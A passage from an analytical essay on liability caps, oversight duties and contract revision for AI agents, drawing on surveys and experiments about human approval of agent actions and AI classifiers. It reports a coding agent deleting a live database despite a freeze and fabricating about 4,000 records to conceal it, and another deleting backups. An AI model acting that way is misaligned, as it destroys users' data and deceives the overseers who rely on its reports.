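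Researchers could check this estimate by repeating Treude's survey of nine coding tools, which recorded their terms on 12 February 2026. OpenAI has already changed its wording, so the other eight tools provide the useful test. The estimate implies that about four to seven of them will have materially changed their terms by February 2028. If no more than one has, the estimate is almost certainly too fast, because even its slow end implies only about a 4% chance of that result.

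Wording about agents in negotiated contracts and templates should change more slowly. For example, the share of newly signed contracts with a clause that lets the customer stop an agent might rise by 15 to 40 percentage points in two years. The lower figure is close to the growth in Common Paper's AI edits and training bans. The upper figure is close to the rise of the New York courts clause in merger agreements, and it applies only if a court ruling or a serious accident gives many lawyers a reason to act together. If the share rises by less than five points by the end of 2028, even the lower figure was too high for this clause.

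Terms would change more slowly across all active contracts than in new ones. Suppose an agent company signs the same number of customers every year and keeps each one for five years on the original terms. If 40% of its new contracts began to include the right to stop the agent, only 16% of its active contracts would have that right after two years. Automatic renewal makes this delay more likely because a contract can continue for years without anyone renegotiating its terms.

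The one-year cap will probably change least. A generous estimate of its speed is the 7% annual rate for software licences, which assumes that every licence that changed had changed its cap. At that rate, the share of new contracts with a one-year cap would fall from Common Paper's 96% to about 67% by mid-2031. The actual share will probably be closer to 96% than to 67%, because most changes to a contract don't affect the cap.

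This estimate assumes that caps in agent contracts start at roughly the same level as in Common Paper's cloud agreements, and that no new law, major ruling or very large loss forces providers to change them. The estimate would be wrong if, without such an event, fewer than two-thirds of new agent contracts had a one-year cap before mid-2031. A fair test would also count claims that are exempt from the cap or have a higher one, because customers could gain much better protection while the main figure stayed the same.

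## Why a provider that disclaims liability learns less about failure

The one-year cap may also last because a provider that uses it learns little about what a higher cap would cost. *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, developed this idea for software sellers. A seller often doesn't know in advance what a promise to its customers will cost. If it makes the promise, it learns how often customers bring claims over product failures and how much it has to pay. If it disclaims the promise, customers have nothing to claim, so it knows no more about the cost when it next revises the contract. A seller gains this knowledge from claims made against it, whereas any drafter can share what has been learned about a widely used clause.

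### A warranty that loses money at first

Suppose a warranty lets a seller charge 10 more a year. Claims will cost either 4 or 20 a year, and the seller thinks the two are equally likely. The average cost is 12, so the seller expects to lose 2 in the first year. If it looks only one year ahead, it will disclaim the warranty.

A seller that can drop the warranty after a year may choose differently, because it will learn the true cost from the first year's claims. If claims cost 4, the seller keeps the warranty and earns 6 in the second year. If they cost 20, it drops the warranty and earns 0.

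| | Claims cost 4 | Claims cost 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, with the warranty | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −2 |
| Year 2, after seeing the claims | Keep it: 6 | Drop it: 0 | 3 |
| Both years | 12 | −10 | 1 |

Over two years the seller expects to gain 1, but only because it can stop offering the warranty. If it had to keep the warranty for both years, it would expect to lose 4. Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option.

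The same reasoning works for other odds. If p is the chance that claims are cheap, the expected result in the first year is:

10 − 4p − 20(1 − p) = 16p − 10

This is positive only if p is above 62.5%. Being able to keep a cheap warranty adds 6p in the second year, for a total of 22p − 10, which is positive once p exceeds about 45%. When p is between those two figures, a seller offers the warranty if it looks two years ahead but disclaims it if it looks only one year ahead.

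The seller that looks one year ahead has no new information the following year, so it makes the same calculation and disclaims again. If 100 sellers did this, about 50 would keep giving up 6 a year. Each decision would be reasonable given what the seller knew, but disclaiming would leave the seller with the same uncertainty that made disclaiming reasonable.

The example assumes that customers pay the full value of the warranty, but they may not. Hoffman and Swedloff (2025), in *Insurers as Contract Influencers*, note that consumers rarely read terms and that firms rarely, if ever, change their prices when standard terms change their expected liability. If the seller could charge only 7 for the warranty, it would expect to lose 5 in the first year and gain 1.5 in the second, so the experiment would not be worth its cost. Business customers who negotiate are more likely to pay for a warranty.

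### The test on software licences

Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler tested the theory on the 264 software licences from 2003 and 2010 that Marotta-Wurgler had already studied with Taylor. They recorded 32 terms in each licence and compared them with the American law of sales, which fills gaps in contracts. For each term, they asked whether the seller's choice would affect what the seller learned.

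For 17 terms, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler judged that it would. They call the choice that exposes a seller to experience the "learning" mode of a term. The law normally adds an implied warranty, a basic promise about quality, to a sale, so a seller can learn from claims unless it disclaims the warranty. The law adds no express warranty, so a seller learns from one only if it chooses to offer it.

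For the other 15 terms, they expected the seller to learn the same amount whatever it chose. A limit on transferring the software to someone else, for example, mainly describes the product.

| Term in 2003 | Share changed by 2010 |
|---|---|
| Choice affects learning, seller in learning mode | 7.2% |
| Choice affects learning, seller not in learning mode | 3.4% |
| Choice does not affect learning | 5.2% |

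Sellers therefore changed terms about twice as often when they could learn from them. For terms in the last row, starting from the legal default made no difference. The gap between the first two rows stayed at about four percentage points when Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler compared terms within the same contract, so it did not come from a few companies that rewrote everything. The gap was also similar whether sellers learned by keeping the legal default or by departing from it, so a tendency to favor the default is an unlikely explanation.

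The absolute effect is small, since about 93% of the terms in learning mode stayed the same for seven years. Terms outside learning mode changed even more slowly.

Sellers also left learning mode more often than they entered it. Among the 17 terms, 3.6% of all observations moved out and 1.7% moved in. One possible reason is that some sellers tried a warranty and found the claims expensive.

The study has no data on claims, so it cannot show that sellers changed their terms because of what they had learned. Some may simply have copied other sellers, since about 90% of the licences disclaimed implied warranties or offered the software "as is". Sorting the terms also involved judgment. In the draft's main table, sellers learn equally with or without a clause choosing the court, while in its appendix they learn only if they leave the clause out.

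The published version, *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts Theory and Evidence* (2022), adds interviews with in-house lawyers that support the statistical findings. According to Hoffman and Swedloff, the work suggests that companies with in-house lawyers revise their terms more readily because those lawyers are better placed to learn from experience. An outside lawyer may never hear what happened after the client signed a contract.

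### What agent providers miss

Most of the standard terms for agents would count as non-learning choices in this study. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler classify a damages cap as non-learning if it is no higher than the purchase price, and a cap of twelve months' fees is the subscription equivalent. Cognition also makes no promise in its agreement about how well the agent performs. OpenAI and Anthropic do promise to cover some copyright claims, so they will learn what those claims cost, but they will learn much less about the cost of deleted databases or wrongful payments.

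Even when a customer has a claim, the cap limits what the provider learns about the loss. The retailer that lost $900,000 to wrongful refunds has no reason to prove more than $60,000 of the loss if that is the most it can recover. The provider would learn only that the loss was at least $60,000, which doesn't help it decide whether it could afford a cap of $300,000.

In the earlier example, neither side knew whether the yearly chance of a claim for the extra $240,000 was closer to 0.1% or 5%. A provider could find out by offering the higher cap to some of its customers for a year. With 20 customers, a year without claims would be weak evidence, because there would be a 36% chance of seeing none even if the rate were 5%. With 100 customers, that chance falls to 0.6%. The expected cost of a 100-customer trial would be $24,000 at the 0.1% rate and $1.2 million at the 5% rate, compared with $6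 million in fees from those customers.

This calculation treats each customer's failure as independent, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a model fails, every policyholder using it may have a loss at the same time. A single fault in a shared model could cost the provider in this trial an extra $24 million. The provider would also learn little about such a fault from a year without one if it occurs only once in twenty years, so it might sensibly exclude these faults from the trial and cover only failures specific to one customer.

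Rapid change also makes experience less valuable. Trout and colleagues expect data on agent failures to become outdated within months. In the warranty example, suppose a new model may replace the old one after the first year and make the first year's claims useless as a guide. The second year is then worth 3 only if the old experience still applies, so the experiment is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds two-thirds. A provider that frequently replaces its models therefore has a stronger reason to disclaim liability than the original example suggests, unless some failures recur from one model to the next.

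### Other sources of knowledge

The model leaves out everything a seller learns from rivals, courts and the news, because those sources are available whatever its contract terms. For agents, these sources may matter a great deal. A provider can often find out that an agent failed without paying for the failure, but it is harder to find out how much the failure cost.

| Source | What a provider can learn | Evidence of the cost of harm |
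|---|---|---|
| System logs | What the agent did | None by themselves |
| Customer complaints | Failures that customers noticed | Only if the customer calculates the loss |
| Published incidents | Kinds of failure and a rough idea of their frequency | Rare and incomplete |
| Lawsuits | How a failure led to a legal claim | Good if a court awards damages publicly |
| Insurance claims | Failures that caused an insured loss | Good, within the limits of the policy |

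Logs are the most detailed source, and a provider may hold millions of them. But Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently: they keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The refund agent's log would list 9,000 completed refunds. Someone would have to compare them with the returns policy to recognise them as errors, and only the retailer would know whether it got any of the money back.

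*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to price insurance from records of an agent's actions. It has to take cost figures from other sources, such as IBM's average of $4.88 million for a data breach, and acknowledges that the tasks it examined involve far smaller stakes. It also adjusts the expected loss for the deductible, the policy limit and doubt about whether the agent was responsible. The records could help with that doubt, but the deductible and limit depend on the contract.

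A complaint can provide some of the missing information if the customer explains what losses the failure caused. Customers have less reason to explain when the contract rules out compensation, and some will cancel their subscriptions instead. A provider could ask for loss reports anyway, perhaps in return for a credit on the next bill. Its lawyers might object, because a plaintiff could later use the reports to argue that the provider knew about a fault.

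Published incidents help providers learn from one another. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and accounts of past failures, though these are too few for reliable estimates of frequency. Trout and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Any maker of coding agents could learn from this case to restrict access to live databases, but could not work out from it what to charge for a promise to cover the damage.

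Lawsuits can supply that figure, but Trout and colleagues point out that many settle out of court and others take months or years. A disclaimer also discourages customers from suing. Claims by outsiders may still succeed, as when Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. A company that supplied such a chatbot under a broad disclaimer might hear about the case but pay nothing.

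Drafters may not act on a ruling even when it is public. In *The Form Knows Best*, Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati draw on more than 170 interviews with senior deal lawyers and report that these lawyers rarely consult case law. *Contracts of Inattention* (2021) finds that parties often leave standard wording alone after a court has interpreted it in a way they did not intend. Software sellers seem to have been more attentive, since their use of terms rose and fell with how often courts enforced them. But they were learning whether a disclaimer would hold up in court, not how much harm it left with customers.

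Insurance claims are the best substitute for a provider's own experience of failure, because an insurer has to put a figure on a loss before it pays. Hoffman and Swedloff interviewed brokers, underwriters, claims staff and lawyers in the liability insurance industry. They found that insurers use their claims experience to advise businesses on contract wording, and sometimes refuse cover to those that lack an important clause. Companies that have never had a claim can learn from this advice, though they may learn how to write a better disclaimer rather than how to build a safer product.

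Insurers miss small losses. Suppose the $900,000 in wrongful refunds came from 90 retailers that lost $10,000 each, and every retailer's policy had a $25,000 deductible. The retailers' insurers would pay nothing and probably wouldn't notice the pattern. The provider's liability insurer wouldn't see the losses either if the provider's disclaimer had kept the retailers from making claims against it.

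The insurers in these interviews doubted that most waivers and damage limits ultimately prevent liability. If they are right, a provider with a broad disclaimer will still receive some claims and learn from them. But their doubts concern consumer contracts, such as the waivers that trampoline park visitors are asked to sign. A court may be more willing to enforce a disclaimer against a business that lost money than against an injured child.

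In medicine, the Closed Claims Project collected insurers' records of malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths and lower premiums. The project had these records because patients could claim against anaesthetists and insurers paid.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents that would include estimated losses and causes as well as descriptions of what happened. Insurers have often kept such data to themselves for a competitive advantage, and major cyber insurers set up a joint data service only in 2021. For AI agents, much of the useful information would have to come from customers' insurers, because customers bear most of the losses under current terms.

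## How the allocation of risk affects who watches the agent

Because customers bear most of the losses, they have the strongest financial reason to prevent them. But a customer can act on that reason only if it knows what might go wrong and can do something about it. A contract can leave a loss with a customer that has no good way to prevent it, while the provider that could prevent it has little reason to spend money doing so.

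Suppose the provider of the refund agent could spend $20,000 a year testing whether each new model reads the returns policy correctly. The tests would cut the yearly chance of $900,000 in wrongful refunds from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is:

(0.05 − 0.01) × $900,000 = $36,000

The tests are worth their cost, but under a cap of $60,000 the provider saves at most $2,400 by running them. The retailer saves the other $33,600. It could offer to pay for the tests, but would have to know that a new model was coming, ask for the right tests and trust the provider to run them.

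If the provider has 100 such customers and a fault in the model would hit all of them, the tests would save it up to $240,000 a year under the same cap, as long as every customer could prove its claim. If only one in twenty could, the saving would fall to $12,000 and the tests would no longer be worth their cost. For faults that affect many customers at once, the difficulty of proving a claim may therefore discourage precautions more than the cap does.

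### Who has the knowledge and who has the control

Reed and colleagues argue that no company in the supply chain has enough of both. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability makes sense only when the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Company | What it knows | What it controls |
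|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's known faults | Training and model updates |
| Agent company | How it connected the model to the payment system | Default settings and the design of approval requests |
| Retailer | Its returns policy and normal volume of refunds | The agent's permissions, spending limits and the staff who check it |

In an article for Above the Law, a legal news site, Mack proposes that each party should be responsible for what it can control and see. A customer that accepts responsibility should be able to find out what the agent did, what triggered the action, which system it affected, when it happened and whether a person approved it. Under this rule, the retailer would answer for its own settings and the provider for its changes to the model.

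Many failures have both causes. For example, the retailer's instructions might be vague in a way that the old model handled well but the new one does not. Mack accepts that causes often overlap, but the rule does not settle how to divide the loss when they do.

A contract could also give information to the party that needs it. Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts will do much of this, because suppliers want to keep information confidential and customers may not know what to ask for. They also expect providers to resist promises about unexpected actions, because such actions are hard to predict. For example, a provider that promised its agent would never issue a wrongful refund would be accepting a risk it could not estimate.

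The provider could more easily promise to take particular precautions. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*, a law firm's guide for customers, predicts that agent contracts will follow cybersecurity contracts in this respect. A software vendor will not guarantee that nobody can break into its systems, but it may promise to use multi-factor authentication and accept liability if it fails to. The refund agent's provider could likewise promise to run the $20,000 tests before every change of model. If it skipped them, the retailer could prove a breach.

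Regulation can help some customers obtain such promises. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service. Suppliers must also give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A bank buying an agent could cite these rules in a negotiation, but most retailers could not.

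Greater liability can also make a company less willing to look for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a fault, while a company that keeps few records can claim it didn't know. They make this argument about regulation, but it applies to contracts too. If liability depended on what the provider knew, the provider might prefer not to compare refunds with the returns policy. A contract that raises liability would work better if it also required the provider to keep records and share them.

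### Amazon's security clause

Amazon's cloud computing terms are an earlier example of a provider assigning a protective duty to its customers. The 2010 terms gave customers "sole responsibility for adequate security, protection and backup" of their data and programs. Amazon also denied liability for unauthorised access, deletion or loss.

The Queen Mary lawyers, whose survey Brookings published, found that customers could carry out only part of this duty. Customers could encrypt files they only stored with Amazon. But a program had to decrypt data before working on it, and while the data was decrypted, customers depended on Amazon's security. The clause still left them with the loss if Amazon let the data leak. The clause suited backups better, because any customer could keep a second copy elsewhere.

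Customers may not have known they had accepted the duty. Companies usually negotiated traditional outsourcing contracts at length, but anyone with a credit card could open a cloud account in minutes. The Queen Mary lawyers worried that such an easy purchase would seem too minor for legal review.

Amazon later described the division as "shared responsibility". It secures the buildings, hardware and underlying software, and customers secure their own data and settings. This matches what each side controls better than the 2010 wording did, but customers kept choosing unsafe settings. In 2017 Deep Root Analytics, a data firm that worked for the Republican Party, exposed records on about 198 million American voters by leaving them in Amazon storage that anyone could open. In November 2018 Amazon introduced a simple way to block public access across an account, and in April 2023 it began blocking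 public access to new storage by default.

Amazon adopted a safer default even though customers still bore the loss from a wrong setting. It had other reasons to act, because each leak damaged confidence in cloud storage. But the default arrived almost six years after the Deep Root leak, and it might have come sooner if Amazon had had to pay for the leaks. The history fits both views, so it is weak evidence about the clause's effect.

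Agents make it harder for customers to fulfil their old duty to keep backups. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups (copies of whole storage drives). According to Lander & Rogers, PocketOS had to start from a three-month-old copy and fill the gaps from emails and calendar entries. A clause that makes the customer responsible for backups protects the data only if the customer keeps a copy that the agent cannot reach.

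### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding agents. Many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and the provider can record the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

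Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They may review plans more carefully because plans come up less often and give them something substantial to judge.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

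Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people interrupted for many reasons, most often to supply technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption is also a poor safeguard against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone reacts.

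In Anthropic's wider data from customers who build their own agents, people seemed to be less involved in harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify these actions and could not see checks that customers made later, so the percentages are rough.

Surveys give more detail, although they depend on people reporting their own habits honestly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

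For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about two kinds of checking that contracts often treat as one: reviewing the code an agent has written, and reviewing an action before the agent takes it. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

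A duty to "evaluate output" could therefore produce careful code review but do little to stop an agent from deleting files. Some developers did look more closely at actions. Those who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without checking them. Such a display gives the reviewer something specific to check, and because it is part of the product, the provider largely decides how good it is.

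### Experiments with planted mistakes

To measure how many bad actions people miss, researchers have to plant mistakes and count how many of them people catch, because an approval rate cannot show this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

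Anthropic also gave the commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. On these figures, a person clicking through requests added almost nothing to the automated check.

The testers had little reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects and had no data to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. The 13.6% figure would probably be higher for an engineer guarding a company's live database, but that engineer's attention would likely also fall during long sessions. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people for constant confirmation does not keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

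People can also miss mistakes when they are trying to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers followed what participants did in 71 of these tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
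|---|---|
| Carried out at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance was not zero.

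Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Feedback may have helped. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their earlier work had performed. They carried out extra checks equally often in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the rounds in the same order.

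### A real check or a record of approval

A review duty requires the customer to check, but the outcome of a contract dispute will usually depend on what the customer can prove. For the 9,000 wrongful refunds, the log would show 9,000 human approvals whether an employee spent 300 hours checking them carefully or five hours clicking "approve" every two seconds.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how misleading such a log can be. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions.

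Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they blocked only about 40% of the extras. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 extras that went ahead in this group. Participants reported feeling in control under every design.

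Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group did. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people approved many extras under both designs.

Current review duties give customers little extra reason to check an agent's output carefully. Cognition's disclaimer, for example, applies whether or not the customer reviewed the output. The customer has a reason to check because it bears the loss, and it would bear that loss even without a duty to review. A duty gives the customer a stronger reason to check when breaching it adds liability, as with GitLaw's indemnity for poor oversight. But the customer can reduce that risk by keeping evidence of oversight, which takes much less work than careful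 checking.

Reed and colleagues call formal compliance of this kind "performative". They argue that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer can see what the system is doing and has the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. Anthropic's rule for credit and medical recommendations meets some of these conditions by requiring a qualified reviewer with power to change the result, but it does not limit how many recommendations the reviewer must handle in an hour.

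A contract could instead require a small number of careful checks. Suppose the refund agent issues 100,000 refunds and 9% are wrong. If an employee spends two minutes on each of 50 randomly chosen refunds, or 100 minutes in total, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes an error. Even if the employee recognised only 39% of the errors, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed defects, the chance of finding at least one would be above 80%. One confirmed error would justify stopping the agent for a closer look. Sampling would work badly for rare disasters such as a deleted database, which call for limits on what the agent can do.

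The parties could also agree to test the reviewers by having the provider insert harmless fake errors into the approval queue and report how many the customer's staff caught. This would measure how well the staff were checking requests and show the customer when reviewers had too many to handle.

The provider also affects how well people check the agent's work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Psychological research traces this tendency partly to the system's design, which the provider controls, and partly to motivation and working conditions, which the customer's organisation controls. An agent that asks reviewers 200 trivial questions a day leaves them less attentive when a question concerns a dangerous action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue. A contract that makes the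 customer solely responsible for review does not account for the provider's effect on its quality.

### Reputation and product design

There are good reasons to think contract terms have little effect on oversight. Most users never read them, and the employee who answers an agent's requests may not know that the employer has accepted a review duty. Salerno and colleagues found that people decided whether to grant permission based mainly on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. More than half were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor.

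Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems, where failures could injure people or disrupt operations, approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more requests. If knowing about real incidents does not make people more careful, a contract term probably won't either.

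A provider may also invest in safety to keep its customers, even if it isn't liable for failures. In the earlier example, the provider with 100 customers collects $6 million a year. If a serious fault drove away 10% of them, it would lose $600,000 in annual fees. Tests that cut the yearly chance of the fault by four percentage points would preserve $24,000 in expected fees, more than their $20,000 cost. The provider has this incentive only if customers notice the fault, blame the provider and can switch to a competitor.

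Product design can quickly change who watches an agent. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. For users who kept the default, auto mode's classifier took over most of the routine checking that people had done. Anthropic did not offer to pay for harmful actions the classifier missed, and it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

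The change to auto mode is evidence that a provider will take on more oversight without accepting more of the loss. It also weakens the case for leaving the whole loss with the customer. When people approved each action, the provider could argue that the customer had the last chance to stop a mistake. With auto mode, Anthropic designs the check, decides when to update it and knows the most about the kinds of mistake it misses. The customer still controls what the agent can reach and can turn the mode off, which is an argument for dividing the loss.

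Contract terms may have more influence on companies than on the individuals who use agents. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers' oversight includes setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A company can impose limits without relying on each employee's attention. Garner Health, for instance, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An administrator who makes such a choice is much more likely to know what the contract requires than a programmer in the middle of a task is.

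A promise to pay that applies only while a safeguard is switched on, like OpenAI's indemnity, therefore has a better chance of working than a general duty to review. For a spending limit, the administrator would make one decision, and both sides could check it in the settings. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so a contract could change practice.

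### Testing the effect of a contract term

No study appears to have isolated the effect of contract terms on how people oversee agents. The surveys and experiments measured what people did, but did not compare people working under different terms. Simply comparing companies would not settle the question, because a cautious company might negotiate a higher liability cap and also watch its agents closely, even if the cap had no effect on its behaviour.

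OpenAI's new agent terms offer a partial test of whether the allocation of risk affects oversight. Researchers with access to usage data could compare how often OpenAI's customers approved or interrupted agents before and after 30 September 2026, when the duty to review actions took effect. They would need a comparison group at a provider whose terms stayed the same. Product changes could still distort the comparison, such as Anthropic's plan, announced in October, to make auto mode the default in most of its other apps.

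A provider could run a better test by offering a randomly chosen half of its customers a higher liability cap if they kept certain safeguards turned on. It could then plant harmless errors and compare how many each half caught. If ordinary reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors and the new terms raised this to 20%, the provider would need about 530 reviewers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of them worked for the same companies, since colleagues share settings and habits. The trial should also record the limits each company set on its agents, because a term could prevent losses by changing those limits even if reviewers paid no more attention.

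## How entrenched terms have been revised after a crisis

If a trial showed that a standard term made agents less safe, someone would still have to change the term. People have changed entrenched terms in government bonds, ship salvage contracts and loans tied to the LIBOR interest rate, each time after the problems had been known for years. All three revisions succeeded, so they are better evidence of how such changes happen than of how often they do.

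### Majority voting in government bonds

Lawyers call the bond term described earlier, which replaced unanimous consent with a large majority vote, a "collective action clause." Mexico's $1 billion issue in February 2003 led the New York market to adopt it. Gelpern and Gulati, in *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, count Bulgaria, Lebanon, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Egypt among the countries that had already used the clause there.

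Officials and academics paid no attention to these early bonds until after Mexico's issue, and the governments that issued them may not have noticed the clause either. London offices of New York law firms had prepared the documents, apparently by copying from an English form. This better term was in use in the New York market for more than five years without starting a trend.

Ecuador's bond exchange in 2000 also had little immediate effect on contract terms. The unanimity rule protected only payment terms, and a smaller majority could change the others. Ecuador asked holders who were accepting its new bonds to vote first to weaken other terms of the old ones, which would make the old bonds much less valuable to anyone who kept them. Investors protested, but *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts* found that the terms of new bonds hardly changed for the next two years. Choi and Gulati see this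 as a sign that the wording stayed in place because it was standard. Inattention could also explain it, since none of the investors whom Gelpern and Gulati later interviewed reported reading the contracts.

The pressure grew in 2001, when the International Monetary Fund proposed a treaty-based procedure, similar to bankruptcy, for governments that could not pay. Governments and investors disliked the plan. The U.S. Treasury promoted collective action clauses instead, and a group of rich countries asked leading lawyers to draft a model. Seven creditors' associations published their own version, which required the support of 85% to 90% of holders. Mexico chose 75%, and in return it raised the vote needed to change most other terms from one half to two-thirds, which made Ecuador's tactic harder to repeat.

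Ahdieh (2005), in *The Role of Groups in Norm Transformation*, observes that in early 2003 few people would have predicted any shift, yet the clause was the new norm by the end of the year. No regulator had required it. Ahdieh credits the many committees and associations involved, which let people in the market coordinate.

Nearly all new bonds included the clause, but bonds already issued kept their old terms. Gelpern and Gulati report that the share of all outstanding international government bonds with the clause rose from 40% to 60% in the three years to February 2006. At that pace, bonds without it would have taken another six years to disappear.

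### What the drafters said about their reasons

Gelpern and Gulati spoke to more than 100 people involved in the change, probably over half of the direct participants. Published accounts had given at least nine explanations for it, and several people and law firms claimed credit. Most interviewees linked the change to fear of the IMF's plan, and only three thought it might have happened without that threat.

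Beyond that, their reasons conflicted. Some wanted to show support for a new approach to crises, while others hoped to win political favour or build a reputation in the market. Few thought the clause would do much to solve a debt crisis, and no official from a borrowing government claimed to have adopted it because it could change the course of one.

These interviews complicate the theory that drafters switch when they expect others to follow. None of the governments that switched early admitted to expecting a market-wide shift, and all of them worried about paying a penalty for going first. Mexico seems to have had other reasons. Switching could help stop talk of the IMF's plan and set 75% as the standard before a weaker borrower accepted the creditors' higher figure. But the officials were speaking afterwards and may not have wanted to admit yielding to American pressure.

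Supporters of the clause also had a useful story that lawyers had copied the old unanimity requirement by mistake from American corporate bonds, where a 1939 law required it. Weidemaier and Gulati consider the lawyers' stories about the clause largely inaccurate. They point out that unanimity could have served a purpose, because a government that makes its debt hard to renegotiate gives lenders some assurance that it intends to pay.

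European officials redesigned the clause for their own bonds after the Greek debt crisis. Gelpern and Gulati (2013) argue in *The wonder-clause* that it was poorly suited to the problem, since European governments could already restructure most of their debt and the clause might make this harder. After more than ninety interviews, they concluded that officials valued it mainly for the message it sent, including to taxpayers tired of bailouts.

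A crisis can therefore lead to a popular revision that does little about the cause. After a serious accident with an agent, for example, a clause requiring human approval of every action would be easy to announce. But people in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so such a clause might not do much to prevent another accident.

### Paying salvors to prevent oil spills

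Lloyd's Open Form is the closest precedent for revising a standard contract to protect outsiders. It is a contract between the owner of a ship in danger and a salvor, the company that rescues it. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, issued the first standard version in 1892 (Bessemer Clark, *The Role of Lloyd's Open Form*). The salvor could start work without agreeing a price, but under the "no cure, no pay" rule it earned nothing if it saved nothing. The reward could never exceed the value of the ship and cargo saved.

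The rule did not reward salvors for protecting people who lived along the coast. The barrister Turner gives the example of a salvor that removed the fuel from a stranded ship but failed to save the ship. The salvor might have prevented a very expensive spill, but it could earn no more than the fuel was worth. The incentive was weakest for badly damaged tankers, which were likely to spill more oil and leave less property to save.

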